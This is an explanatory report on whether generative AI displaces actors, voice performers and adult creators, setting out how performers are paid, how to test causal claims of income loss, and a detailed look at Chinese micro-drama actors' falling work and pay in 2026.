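# Do AI systems cost performers their income, and should their losses be treated differently from other workers'?

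## How performers are paid and how generative AI can replace them

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of text, images, sound or video and produces new material of the same kind. Current systems can produce a voice, a face or a short filmed scene that many people mistake for a recording of a real person. Actors, voice performers and adult performers make their living from such recordings, and many of them say the software is taking their work. Losing paid work or income because a technology now does the work is usually called displacement.

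People who bring a claim of displacement to a legislator, a union officer or a reporter usually want a result, such as a law, a contract clause or a news story. Whoever judges the claim needs answers to five questions. It makes sense to take them in this order, because the loss and its cause should be established before anyone chooses a remedy.

1. Have these performers lost income, and how much?
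2. Did AI cause the loss, or would it have happened anyway?
3. How does it compare with what technology has done to workers in other trades?
4. Does it justify a public response?
5. Which response would reach the people who lost?

Performers can lose income in ways that job counts don't show, so establishing a loss requires knowing how they are paid.

### What performers sell

Screen actors are mostly paid by the day. In the United States, a contract between the studios and SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen and broadcast performers, sets their minimum pay. According to the *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) from the AMPTP, the studios' bargaining body, the minimum since July 2026 has been $1,283 a day for day performers and $4,456 a week for weekly performers. Background actors, who fill out scenes without speaking, earn at least $231 a day. Well-known actors negotiate far higher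 pay. Minimums are far lower on small productions, such as $257 a day on an ultra-low-budget film, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026).

Many screen actors also receive residuals, further payments each time someone reuses a recorded performance. SAG-AFTRA distinguishes fixed residuals, which depend on the number of runs, from revenue residuals, which are a share of gross receipts. Both are paid only for showings that the original fee did not cover. *UK Audiovisual Performers* (Ehlinger, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of members of a society that collects royalties for performers. Among respondents who spent at least half their working time performing, about two-thirds received payments for reuse from television abroad, half from terrestrial broadcasts and a quarter from subscription services. Nearly all respondents (96%) thought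 that buy-outs, single payments that also cover later uses, were becoming more common.

Advertising works similarly. Under SAG-AFTRA's (2025) rate sheet for commercials, performers earn a session fee for the recording and further fees that depend on where and for how long the advertisement runs. Use in the United Kingdom, for instance, costs the advertiser three more session fees. An actor who loses a part in a series or a commercial therefore loses both the day's pay and later payments over months or years, so an estimate of the loss made soon afterwards will be too low.

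Voice performers charge by the session for games, dubbing and advertisements, and audiobook narrators commonly charge for each finished hour of audio. With generative AI, performers can also sell a one-time licence, which gives the buyer the right to generate new performances from their voice or likeness for a single payment. A producer who wants another recording after an ordinary session has to hire the performer again, but a producer with a one-time licence may not need to.

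Adult creators, who sell sexual content or live shows directly to customers through online platforms, receive neither session fees nor residuals. Their customers pay a monthly subscription, tip during live shows or in messages, and commission custom videos, and the platform keeps a share. Creators' income depends on customers rather than a producer's budget, so it falls when customers leave or spend less. Adult performers who work for studios usually get a flat fee per scene.

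### Why a loss is hard to see in the statistics

Most British performers are self-employed, and their work fits the signs of self-employment in the *Employment Status Manual* of HMRC, the UK tax authority. These include short engagements for different producers, with gaps between them, and spending on agents, training and auditions that may never lead to a job. American productions, by contrast, commonly put actors on a payroll even for a single day. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile *Actors*, self-employed people held only 23% of the 67,500 acting jobs in 2025. Those jobs are still short, usually lasting between a day and a few months, and many actors do other work to support themselves.

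Official figures measure this kind of work poorly. British estimates of creative incomes draw on payroll tax records, which leave out self-employed earnings, as Ehlinger and colleagues point out. American wage data also leave out the self-employed, and the headline figure for actors is an hourly median, $29.05 in May 2025. An actor whose bookings drop from forty days a year to twenty loses half their annual acting income, but the hourly median may not change.

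Surveys of performers fill some of the gap. The British survey found that people whose main occupation was performing had median earnings from it of £17,500 before tax in 2022/23. The mean was much higher, at £42,574, because a few stars earn so much. Claims about "average" performer income should specify the mean or the median, since one star's bad year can lower the mean without changing the median. Half of this group earned less from all their work combined than they would have in a full-time minimum-wage job.

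The survey is a useful baseline, but its sample has gaps. About 12% of the members who received the invitation replied. Only three respondents were under 25, and newcomers, who depend most on small parts, are nearly absent. Membership requires screen work, so the survey excludes narrators who have only recorded audiobooks.

Because performers' earnings are low and uneven, a small loss can also have a large effect. To qualify for the union's health insurance through earnings in 2026, an American performer needs $28,090, according to the SAG-AFTRA Health Plan's *Earned Eligibility*, which takes 22 days at the minimum daily rate. A performer who works 21 days at that rate qualifies only by meeting the plan's alternative test of 108 eligibility days.

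### How AI can take income away

A producer can give a role to a synthetic performer, a generated character that is not a copy of any identifiable person. In 2025 the AI production company Particle6 introduced one, Tilly Norwood, as an actress, according to Hannan's *AI & the Film Industry* (2026). Actors lose work when a producer casts such a character in a part one of them would otherwise have played. Extras are easier to replace. In October 2025 the investor Kevin O'Leary, who was promoting a film he had acted in, argued that AI extras could save millions of dollars. At $231 a day, each million saved on union background wages equals roughly 4,300 days of work. Producers also avoid other risks, since Hannan notes that a generated actor cannot get injured, quarrel with the crew or hurt the box office with a scandal.

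A performer may keep a job but lose its repeat sessions to a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of an identifiable performer's face, body or voice. Game actors normally come back for "pick-ups", short sessions to re-record flawed lines. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a well-known voice actor said she found that a game company had cloned her voice for the pick-ups instead of hiring her again. She said legal proceedings were under way. Her account is one side of a dispute, and the study, which collected voluntary reports from 96 voice actors, did not try to measure how common such cases are. It does show how a count of jobs can miss a loss, since she was still the voice of the character.

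Generated material can also draw away the audience. Storytel, a Swedish audiobook service, lets listeners replace the original narrator with an AI voice, according to Fokus' *Vem är egentligen rösten?* (2026). A narrator paid a flat fee loses nothing on that book, but one paid a royalty tied to listening might earn less. The larger risk is losing future commissions if publishers conclude that listeners do not mind the substitute. Adult creators have no flat fee to protect them, so they lose a monthly payment when a subscriber leaves for a generated character.

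Finally, the possibility of replacement can lower rates even when performers keep their jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company pays an actor $1,000 a session because similar actors charge the same. Generated speech then becomes available for $200, and the company values a human reading at $300 more than that. It will now pay the actor no more than $500. If the actor accepts, they keep the job but earn half as much. A union agreement now allows game actors to license replicas of their voices to studios, and Sharma and colleagues describe actors' fears that even consensual cloning will devalue human work and shift bargaining power to the studios. These fears are about the future, and nobody has yet estimated the size of such effects in game acting. Union minimums limit how far fees can fall, so the effect should appear mainly in non-union work and among performers who used to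 earn above the minimum.

Falling rates alone do not show that AI is the cause. British performers surveyed in early 2024 felt that initial fees, residuals and royalties had lost value over the previous five years, a period that began well before AI-generated performances were good enough to compete with them.

### How AI can add income

Licensing is the clearest way performers can gain from generative AI. According to 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI*, one listing on a jobs board offered up to $80,000 for 19 hours of work on a technology company's AI project, while a national campaign for a big brand might pay $6,000. The full fee is a lot of money for someone with an irregular income, but it equals about thirteen such campaigns. If it buys a one-time licence, the performer loses money overall once the generated voice has replaced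 them in more than thirteen campaigns they would otherwise have had. Other voice actors, who received nothing, may lose work to it as well. A licence that pays again for each new use, as residuals do, would spread the risk differently.

AI could also create work for performers if it cuts the cost of sets, effects or dubbing, because producers may then make films they would otherwise have dropped. The number of jobs could rise without income rising, since an actor paid the ultra-low-budget rate has to work five days to earn what one day pays at the standard minimum.

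Performers can also use generative AI themselves. HMRC lists self-taping equipment among the costs that performers bear without any promise of work, and software that edits a tape or reads the other part in a scene can reduce the cost of auditioning. A narrator can offer a book in a second language in their own cloned voice. An adult creator can save hours by having a language model draft replies to subscribers, although some subscribers may feel cheated if they find out.

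These gains and losses often fall on different people. A few performers who license their voices may earn well from a system that takes bookings from hundreds of others, so a company that cites the licence fees and a union that cites the lost bookings can both be right.

### Complaints about consent and training

Complaints about displacement often come with two others, about the use of a performer's likeness without consent and about companies training AI systems on recordings without paying the people in them. Each of the three problems can occur without the others, and a claim that combines them is hard to check.

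Some performers have had their likeness copied with AI. In one case, someone used AI to make the voice actor Erica Lindbeck appear to sing lyrics in the voice of a character she had played. The video came down at her request, but she was then harassed and deleted her Twitter account. That is a serious injury, though there is no sign that she lost a booking because of it. In the British survey, 8% of performers said somebody had made a digital lookalike or soundalike of them without their consent, and 19% said somebody had asked them for images or audio to make one. Neither figure measures how many performers lost work.

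Performers can lose work to AI even when nobody violates their consent. A synthetic extra copies nobody in particular, and a performer who signed a fair licence may still get fewer calls. People can also object to the terms of an agreement, as well as to the lack of one. Knapp (2026), in *UK Agents Condemn AI Clauses in Contracts for Child Voice Actors*, reports that more than 900 people signed an open letter against such clauses.

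A company can train an AI system on performers' recordings without paying them, but also without imitating them or taking their work. Researchers have built speech datasets from audiobooks and from more than a million YouTube clips of celebrities. A company that uses such recordings only to train a transcription system has arguably taken something of value from the speakers, but it has not imitated any of them, and no performer was earning a living from transcription.

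A single dispute can raise questions of both consent and displacement. The voice actors Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued the AI company Lovo, alleging that it obtained voice samples from them for what they understood to be a limited project and used the samples to create synthetic voices, which then appeared in podcasts and promotional material. They could use the samples and correspondence to prove that they had not consented to this use, but to prove displacement they would need different evidence, such as bookings that stopped, clients who switched to the synthetic voices, or fees that fell after those voices went on sale.

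## How to tell whether AI caused a loss of income

Lehrman and Sage could look for evidence of displacement in their own bookings. A union that says AI has cost its members work needs evidence about a whole group. It has to compare what the group earned with what the same people would have earned without AI, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the answer depends on how well someone estimates it.

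Testing whether AI caused a loss of income takes six steps: define the group and its work, choose an outcome, fix a baseline date, estimate what the outcome would have been without AI, check for other causes, and state how uncertain the result is.

### Defining the loss

The group of performers studied should be narrow enough for a loss to show. American employment statistics put stage, screen and voice actors in one occupation. Suppose, for illustration, that voice work brings in a tenth of all actors' income and AI takes 30% of that tenth. Actors' total income then falls by only 3%, which most surveys are too small to detect. But a claimant shouldn't choose the group by who lost work, because such a group will always show a loss. It is safer to define the group by what people did before the technology arrived, such as narrating at least two audiobooks in 2021, and to keep following everyone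 in it.

AI can affect a performer's number of jobs, hours, fee per job or yearly income, and these don't always change together. A narrator who records 20 books at $2,500 each earns $50,000. If the fee falls to $2,000 and the narrator records 21 books, income falls by 16% even though the number of jobs rises by 5%. For a claim about livelihoods, yearly income from performing is usually the best measure, though residuals can delay part of the loss. Data on bookings and fees are still useful for showing how the loss happened.

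Baseline income should come from the last period before the tool in question could affect the work. Many studies use November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as the dividing line, but a text chatbot could not replace a narrator. A better dividing line for narrators is when publishers could first buy convincing synthetic voices. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses the launch of an image generator as the dividing line for illustrators on the art-sharing site Pixiv, and compares them with comic artists, whom the tool affected less. An average of several years before the dividing line is better than a single year, since one unusually good year makes any later fall look large.

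### Comparing performers with a similar group

The usual way to estimate what performers would have earned without AI is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in income of an affected group with that of a similar unaffected group. The example below uses invented numbers.

| | Average income before | Average income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobook narrators | $50,000 | $42,000 | −16% |
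| Stage actors | $40,000 | $38,000 | −5% |
| Difference | | | −11 percentage points |

The 5% fall in stage actors' income is an estimate of how much narrators' income would have fallen without AI. On that estimate, narrators would have earned an average of $47,500 without AI, so AI cost them $5,500 each and other causes cost them $2,500.

In dollars, the same data show that stage actors lost $2,000 and narrators lost $8,000, so the estimated loss from AI is $6,000 instead of $5,500. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) explains that two groups may follow parallel trends in one unit but not in another. Percentages usually make more sense when the groups start from different incomes, but the claimant should choose the unit before seeing the results.

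*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions behind this method. The main one is parallel trends, which means that without the technology the two groups' average incomes would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Stage actors could be a poor comparison for narrators because theatres closed during the pandemic and then reopened, while narrators could keep recording at home. If stage incomes were still recovering after the baseline date, the comparison would exaggerate the loss from AI. Researchers often check whether the two groups' incomes moved together in earlier years, but Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often miss real differences in trends.

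The method also assumes that the technology had no effect before the baseline date. If publishers had already held back commissions because they expected AI voices soon, narrators' baseline income would be too low and the estimated loss too small.

A third assumption is that the technology doesn't affect the comparison group. Narrators who lose work may audition for the stage, which could push down stage actors' fees and make the narrators' loss look smaller than it is. If researchers compare the number of people employed instead, the loss looks too large, because each narrator who moves to the stage reduces the number of narrators and increases the number of stage actors.

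Claims about performers often have two problems. Publishers adopt AI voices at different times, so standard calculations can compare late adopters with early adopters whose narrators have already lost work. Roth and colleagues show that this can even reverse the sign of the result, so the comparison group should include only narrators whose publishers haven't adopted the technology yet. The usual formulas for uncertainty also assume many affected and unaffected groups. If a study compares one affected occupation with one unaffected occupation, a single large publisher's bad year could produce the whole difference, however many people answer the survey.

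### Counting the people who dropped out

The table above may leave out the narrators who lost the most. Suppose the survey began with 200 narrators, and 20 of them now earn nothing from narration and no longer answer. The $42,000 is then the average for the remaining 180. Counting the other 20 as earning zero lowers the average to $37,800, a fall of 24.4% instead of 16%. If no stage actors dropped out, the difference-in-differences estimate changes from −11 to −19.4 percentage points.

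This mistake, called survivorship bias, can make a loss look like a gain, because low earners often leave first. *The Illusion of Wage Growth* (Crust, Daly and Hobijn, 2020) found that American wage growth sped up in 2020 while unemployment rose sharply. Almost all of the acceleration came from low-paid workers dropping out of the average when they lost their jobs, and pay growth for people who stayed in work was flat. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, gives a small example in which growth in average hourly earnings jumps from 3.79% to 18.36% because one worker leaves, although the others get no rise.

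To measure lost income, a study needs to follow the same people over time and record zero income for those who earn nothing. The Dallas Fed does this by matching individuals in a government survey over 12 months, but it loses track of people who move. A union's health or pension plan may have better records for the union's members, but only for union work.

People also stop performing for reasons unrelated to AI, so the comparison group needs the same correction. If 10 of the 200 stage actors had also dropped out and earned nothing, the true average for all 200 would be $36,100, a fall of 9.75%, and the estimate for narrators would be about −15 percentage points.

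### Checking for other causes

Performers' incomes can fall for reasons other than AI. In 2023, strikes by actors and writers stopped much American production for months. Producers may also make fewer programmes when borrowing is expensive, or move them abroad. Even a good comparison group accounts only for causes that affect both groups equally, and a strike against film studios doesn't affect stage actors in the same way as film actors.

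One check is whether people who face more competition from AI lose more. Kim and colleagues found that illustrators cut their uploads most if they drew characters that AI users also often drew, such as Pokémon. A strike or a recession would not easily produce this pattern. A similar check for narrators would compare genres where publishers use many synthetic voices with genres where they use few.

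Another check is a placebo test, which repeats the comparison for a period before the technology existed and should find no effect. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares employment in the American occupations most and least exposed to AI. In one version, employment in the exposed occupations rose by 0.6% relative to the others between late 2022 and early 2025. The same comparison for 2015 to 2017, before generative AI was in use, gave a relative fall of about 4%. That fall was within the range of chance, which is a reason not to treat a 4% fall today as strong evidence of an AI effect. Meng and Chen also note that young workers in exposed occupations had similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

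### What Makridis found about artists

Makridis (2025) used these methods in a rare national study of artists, *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. The study compared American artistic occupations that language models could affect a lot with those they could affect little, from 2017 to 2024.

It combines three kinds of data. Employers' reports to the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure payroll jobs and wages. The American Community Survey, a large household survey, adds freelancers. Gallup's panel of workers shows how people use AI in their jobs.

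Neither the employer data nor the household survey shows a clear collapse in earnings. In the employer data, wages in more exposed artistic occupations grew about as fast as in less exposed ones. In the household survey, artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023 but lost part of that gain in 2024. The employment results are less stable, since only some versions of the analysis show weaker job growth in exposed occupations in 2023.

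Hours changed more clearly than income. Makridis reports in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* that artists in occupations exposed to AI began working longer hours in 2022 and were still doing so in 2024. If hours rise and yearly income barely changes, hourly pay falls. But ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it can hardly explain a rise already present in the 2022 data. Recovery from the pandemic is another possible cause.

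The Gallup data suggest that artists mostly use AI to support their own work. About a quarter of artists use it frequently, compared with a fifth of all workers, and they often use it to generate ideas or automate small tasks. The survey covers people who still have jobs, so it doesn't show whether clients have replaced others with AI.

In *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), an interview with his own school, the W. P. Carey School of Business, Makridis said the statistical uncertainty was high and the data covered the early days of generative AI. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in pay across the arts up to 2024, but much weaker evidence about performers because of how it measures exposure to AI.

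### Why exposure scores can miss performers

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work an AI system could do or assist. Makridis used the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), for which people and a language model rated thousands of tasks from a US government database. A task counts fully if a language model alone could halve the time a worker needs without lowering quality, half if this would take additional software, and zero otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, one that counts fully and two that count half, would score (1 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.2.

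Composers and music directors score about 0.70 and special effects artists 0.54, while actors score 0.18 and dancers 0.04. Actors score low because of the instructions Eloundou and colleagues gave their raters. Raters were told to give zero to tasks that need a lot of in-person interaction. The instructions described a system that reads and writes text and, in a separate category, one that can also view, caption and create images, but they didn't mention software that generates speech or video.

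The scores also measure how much faster a worker could do a task, not whether a customer still needs the worker. When a producer buys a synthetic voice instead of hiring a narrator, the narrator loses work without becoming any faster. Eloundou and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish technology that helps workers from technology that displaces them.

The comparison treats actors as nearly unaffected by AI because their exposure score is low. If voice and video tools had cut actors' income, the less exposed occupations would have done worse as a group, making the more exposed ones look better. The comparison could therefore hide the loss that performers complain about, or even make it look as if AI had benefited other artists.

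Newer scores don't solve the problem. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) updates the scoring instructions for current systems that can browse the web and use office software, but the instructions cover understanding images and video, not generating a performance. The paper also adjusts one version of its scores to match records of how people use the chatbot Claude, which would not include a publisher using a specialist voice service. Such services have become good at performing. The system in *HeyGen Voice* (2026), for example, clones a voice from a recording and can deliver a script the way a professional narrator would in a studio.

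The scores are also unstable. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three newer AI models applied the 2023 instructions. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between the models, and they disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine mental and physical tasks, which arguably include acting. The paper also reports that scores from different research teams correlate weakly and sometimes negatively.

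A fixed score can't capture changes within an occupation either. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, studied about 9.4 million American job advertisements and found that average exposure fell after mid-2023. About 52% of that fall came from employers advertising different jobs and about 39% from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. A fixed score would also miss the loss to the game actor who keeps a role but loses the pick-up sessions, because her occupation and employer stay the same.

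For performers, it would be better to measure competition from AI directly, for instance by the share of new audiobooks in each genre that have a synthetic narrator. Records of individual jobs would also help. Freelance platforms keep such records, and according to Wang and colleagues, studies of these platforms generally find that demand or earnings fell for writing and translation.

### How much a finding of "no effect" can hide

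Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with low power will often report "no significant effect" even when the loss is real, so the reader needs to know which losses the data rule out.

Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison of the whole American workforce by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, covering early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in occupations more exposed to AI rose by about 1.3% relative to less exposed ones, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 8%. If a study of actors produced the same interval, "no significant effect" would be compatible with anything from a loss of about 3,300 of America's 67,500 acting jobs to a gain of more than 5,000.

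Meng and Chen then tested an extreme case in which employers turn all the time that workers save with AI into fewer jobs. Workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. In the extreme case, employment falls by about 36 hours for every 100 hours of work done with AI. The data are consistent with a fall of up to 39 hours, so the extreme case is possible, but the calculation doesn't show that it happened. The calculation also assumes that AI use rises in proportion to exposure, and Meng and Chen chose some of their methods after seeing results.

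A reader without the underlying data can roughly estimate the smallest effect that a study would detect four times out of five by multiplying the width of its 95% interval by 0.7. The Budget Lab interval is about 13 points wide, so the comparison would reliably detect only losses of about 9% or more. Studies of a few artistic occupations use much less data, so their intervals will usually be wider.

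More data would reduce the uncertainty only slowly. In a separate comparison across 686 occupations, Meng and Chen calculated that the standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, would have to fall by 51% to 64% before the data could start to exclude their extreme case. That would take roughly four to eight times as much data, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

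### What self-selected surveys can show

Official data include so little about performers that unions and researchers often run their own surveys, which provide much of the evidence on voice actors and adult creators. Often an organisation posts a link and anyone can respond, but people who have lost work have more reason to do so.

OPRE (2024), a US government research office, notes that such surveys have no sampling frame, a list of everyone who could have taken part, so nobody knows whom they miss. Weighting the answers to match the group's age or sex helps only if the people who replied resemble those who didn't in other ways. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes guidance from AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, that reporting a margin of sampling error for these samples is misleading.

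A survey that invites everyone on a list can have a similar problem if few people answer. Suppose a union emails 5,000 members, 500 reply, and 300 of them say they lost work to AI. The reported share would be 60%. If none of the members who didn't reply lost work, the true share is 6%, and if all of them did, it is 96%.

If the 300 members who replied can support their accounts with emails, contracts or invoices, the union has still established at least 300 cases. Their replies can also show how displacement happens, which clients are involved and which kinds of work to study next.

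Performers know when a client stops calling, but they often don't know why. These surveys are more useful if they ask for the previous year's income from the performer's tax return and the number of bookings from each client, and if the union asks the same people again a year later.

### Common errors

Most faulty claims, from either side, have a sign that a reader can spot without any statistics.

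| Error | Sign that gives it away |
|---|---|
| Reporting exposure as job losses | The figure is a share of jobs "at risk", with no data on bookings or pay |
| Counting only survivors | The later survey has fewer people, or nobody in it reports zero income |
| Leaving out the comparison group | The claim rests on one before-and-after figure |
| Choosing a convenient date | The loss shrinks sharply if the baseline moves by a year |
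| Blaming AI for an older decline | The fall began before the tool was on sale |
| Comparing with a group that AI also affects | People in the comparison group say they are losing work to AI too |
| Switching outcomes | The claim is about yearly income but the evidence is about hourly pay or the number of jobs |
| Counting losses but not gains | There is a list of cancelled bookings but no total for the year |
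| Treating "no effect" as proof of no loss | There is no interval, or the interval includes a loss large enough to matter |
| Treating volunteers as a random sample | The survey recruited people through a public link but reports a margin of error |

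## Film, television and short-drama actors

China's micro-dramas are the clearest case so far of screen actors losing work to AI. These are serials made for phones, with episodes of about two minutes or less. A whole series can be as long as a feature film, but crews usually shoot it in about a week. Hengdian, a studio town in eastern China, hosted 4,016 of these shoots in 2025, according to Xinmin Weekly's *AI“入侵”短剧，横店准备好了吗？* (2026). In February 2026 ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a video generator that can produce realistic people. ByteDance also owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Hongguo, a leading micro-drama platform. Within weeks, actors in Hengdian noticed that crews weren't coming back from the New Year holiday.

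News reports since then have repeated the same few figures. More than 95% of new micro-dramas in the first quarter of 2026 were AI-generated, up from almost none a year earlier. The number of live-action titles fell by about 75%. By July, pay had fallen by more than half for leading actors and by more than 80% for mid-tier actors, and the lowest-paid extras were earning less than 100 yuan (about $15) a day. These figures come from different sources, and none of them measures actors' yearly income.

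### What the Chinese figures count

The 95% figure comes from the China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body. It counted about 128,000 micro-dramas that went online in the first quarter, about 122,000 of them made with AI. *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same total. The AI share was near zero a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI is rewriting China’s filmmaking rulebook, but the script isn’t finished* (2026).

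AI's share of new titles is a poor measure of actors' work, because AI titles are so cheap that companies release them in huge numbers. By the association's count, about 6,000 titles were made without AI. If live-action titles fell by 75%, there were about 24,000 a year earlier. If companies had still made 24,000, AI would have accounted for 84% of new titles even though no actor had lost a part. Many AI titles are cartoons, which never had actors on screen.

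The market research firm DataEye counted 220,000 new AI micro-dramas on Douyin in the first half of 2026, with 500 billion views between them, according to McCarthy and Jiang's CNN report *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China's microdrama scene*. AI's share of viewing can't be calculated without the views of live-action titles over the same months. A few hits account for much of the success. An AI micro-drama developer quoted in ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) said only about 1,000 of the 220,000 had passed 100 million views or made money. Live-action series still appear in Hongguo's top ten.

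Barmack's *Will Audiences Watch AI Actors?* reports that "digital humans" feature in 38% of China's top 100 short-form shows. DataEye published the same percentage for January 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, but its list ranked only animated dramas, according to GMT8 Press' *AI reshapes the production mode of short drama* (2026). If Barmack's figure comes from that list, it doesn't show how common digital humans are in the series that used to hire actors.

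The 75% fall is the figure closest to actors' work, but it has the weakest source. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives it as the fall in the number of live-action series in the first quarter and credits "Chinese media reports". *短剧行业寒冬* (虎嗅, 2026), from a Chinese business news site, gives it as the fall in shoots started and names no source. Those are different measures, since a series released in January may have been shot the previous autumn.

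虎嗅 also reports a much smaller fall for Hengdian, where an average of 22.75 crews worked each week in the first half of 2026, down by almost a quarter. That implies about 30 crews a week a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with 4,016 shoots in 2025. If each shoot took a week, about 77 crews would have been at work at any time. The weekly figure probably covers only some crews, so it may understate the fall. The fall was certainly large, since 80% of Hengdian's sound stages stood empty and a casting worker who had nearly 100 projects in 2025 had fewer than ten in 2026. An exact figure would require a count of shooting permits or crew registrations.

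Chen (2026) reported the pay figures in English in *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters*, crediting them to the state broadcaster CCTV. Chen doesn't specify whether the figures for leading and mid-tier actors are day rates, fees per series or monthly incomes, or what date the falls are measured from.

Other reports disagree about how much the top actors lost. The casting worker told 虎嗅 that top actors' day rate had dropped from a peak of 50,000–100,000 yuan to about 10,000. The site describes this as a fall of nearly 50%, but it is actually 80–90%. In August, 华龙网's *短剧演员降薪到日薪4万？* (2026) carried reports of a cut to 40,000 yuan a day, which would be a fall of 20–60% from the same peak. Hongguo replied to the reports that the market sets actors' pay.

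Mid-tier actors probably lost a larger share. Some told McCarthy and Jiang that producers were offering 300 yuan a day for leading roles that used to pay thousands. A fall from 2,000 yuan to 300 would be 85%, in line with CCTV's figure. But these were the offers actors remembered best, and some leads were still offered more. *短剧霸总男主角讨薪2000元 行业欠薪与AI冲击双重困境* (2026), from the Tianjin news site 今晚在线, describes a lead actor whose agreed fee was 2,000 yuan for two days on a series released around July.

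The figure for extras may not show a fall. Hengdian had already cut extras' pay from 15 to 13.5 yuan an hour in November 2024, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese TV studio famed for imperial dramas slashes extras' wages* (2024). At that rate, an extra earns 94.5 yuan for seven hours' work, which is already in double digits. To show a loss from AI, a claimant would need extras' daily earnings from 2025 for shifts of the same length.

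### How much income an actor has left

An actor's income is the day rate multiplied by the number of days worked, so two falls that each look manageable can together remove most of it. An actor who gets half the old rate for a quarter of the old days earns 12.5% of the old income (0.5 × 0.25). This calculation works only if the pay figure is a day rate. If CCTV was reporting monthly income, its figure already includes the effect of the lost days, and multiplying again would count them twice.

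| How to read the pay figures | Leading actors keep | Mid-tier actors keep |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 50% | 20% |
| Day rate, with a quarter of the days lost | 37.5% | 15% |
| Day rate, with three-quarters of the days lost | 12.5% | 5% |

Because CCTV reported falls of "over" 50% and 80%, these percentages are upper limits. The second and third rows use the two estimates of the fall in shoots, a quarter at Hengdian and three-quarters nationally. The fall in shoots doesn't exactly match the fall in each actor's days, because some actors left the business. If shoots fall by 75% and half the actors leave, those who remain lose only half their days, but the original group still loses 75% overall because those who left earn nothing from acting.

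Individual accounts fall within this range. Junlin, a 24-year-old who plays assassins and other action roles, told McCarthy and Jiang that she had been filming about 25 days a month in the spring but worked only seven in June. Her working days fell to about 28% of their earlier number, and if her rate also halved, her income would have fallen to about 14% of what it had been. Seedance 2.0 came out in February but she was still busy in the spring, so AI hadn't reduced every actor's work at once.

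Most performers had little income to lose even during the boom. Guan (2026) describes an actor, Cheng Qiao, who made 800 to 1,500 yuan a day in leading or supporting roles in 2025 and more than 10,000 yuan in a good month, or seven to 13 days of work. Peking University researchers 张, 蒋 and colleagues (2026) estimated in *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* that micro-dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025, including crew, and used 36.85 million days of labour. That is about 53 days a year per person, so counting each of the 690,000 as a full-time job would greatly overstate the income at risk.

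### Whether AI caused the fall

The size of the loss depends on the baseline, because micro-drama pay rose very fast before it fell. In November 2023, leading actors on several productions told Xinmin Weekly that they earned 1,000 to 2,000 yuan a day. By 2025, one expensive production was paying its lead 70,000. Top pay would probably have fallen somewhat anyway once the boom cooled. But that cooling can't explain offers of 300 yuan, because they are well below what leads earned in 2023.

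Yin Jiaxuan, an actor who now works partly at tourist attractions, says AI is only one cause of performers' losses. Jiang (2026), in *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*, quotes him also blaming lower investment across film and television, fewer shoots and changes in platform policy. Yin would consider licensing his own likeness, so he isn't simply defending live action. Hengdian's managers attributed the 2024 cut in extras' pay to rising costs in a weak economy, which also supports his view. But fewer shoots and the platform's decisions can be results of AI as well as separate causes.

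Free series made up about 66% of the micro-drama market by value in 2025, so many producers depend on payments from the platform Hongguo rather than from viewers. In early March 2026, reports spread that Hongguo had suspended batches of live-action projects and ended guaranteed payments. Li Liang, a vice-president at Douyin's parent group, replied that the company was adjusting the guarantees and would keep increasing its investment in live action.

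The guarantees survived in some form. *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* (Tang, 2026) reports that Hongguo was guaranteeing about 300,000 yuan for a live-action series and about 100,000 for an AI one. A typical 60-episode live-action series costs 500,000 to 600,000 yuan, so a producer has to cut the budget roughly in half before the guarantee covers it. Caixin Global's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026) reports that by June contractors were making AI dramas for 200 yuan a minute, down from 800 to 1,000. At that price, a two-hour AI drama costs 24,000 yuan, and the guarantee leaves a profit of 76,000.

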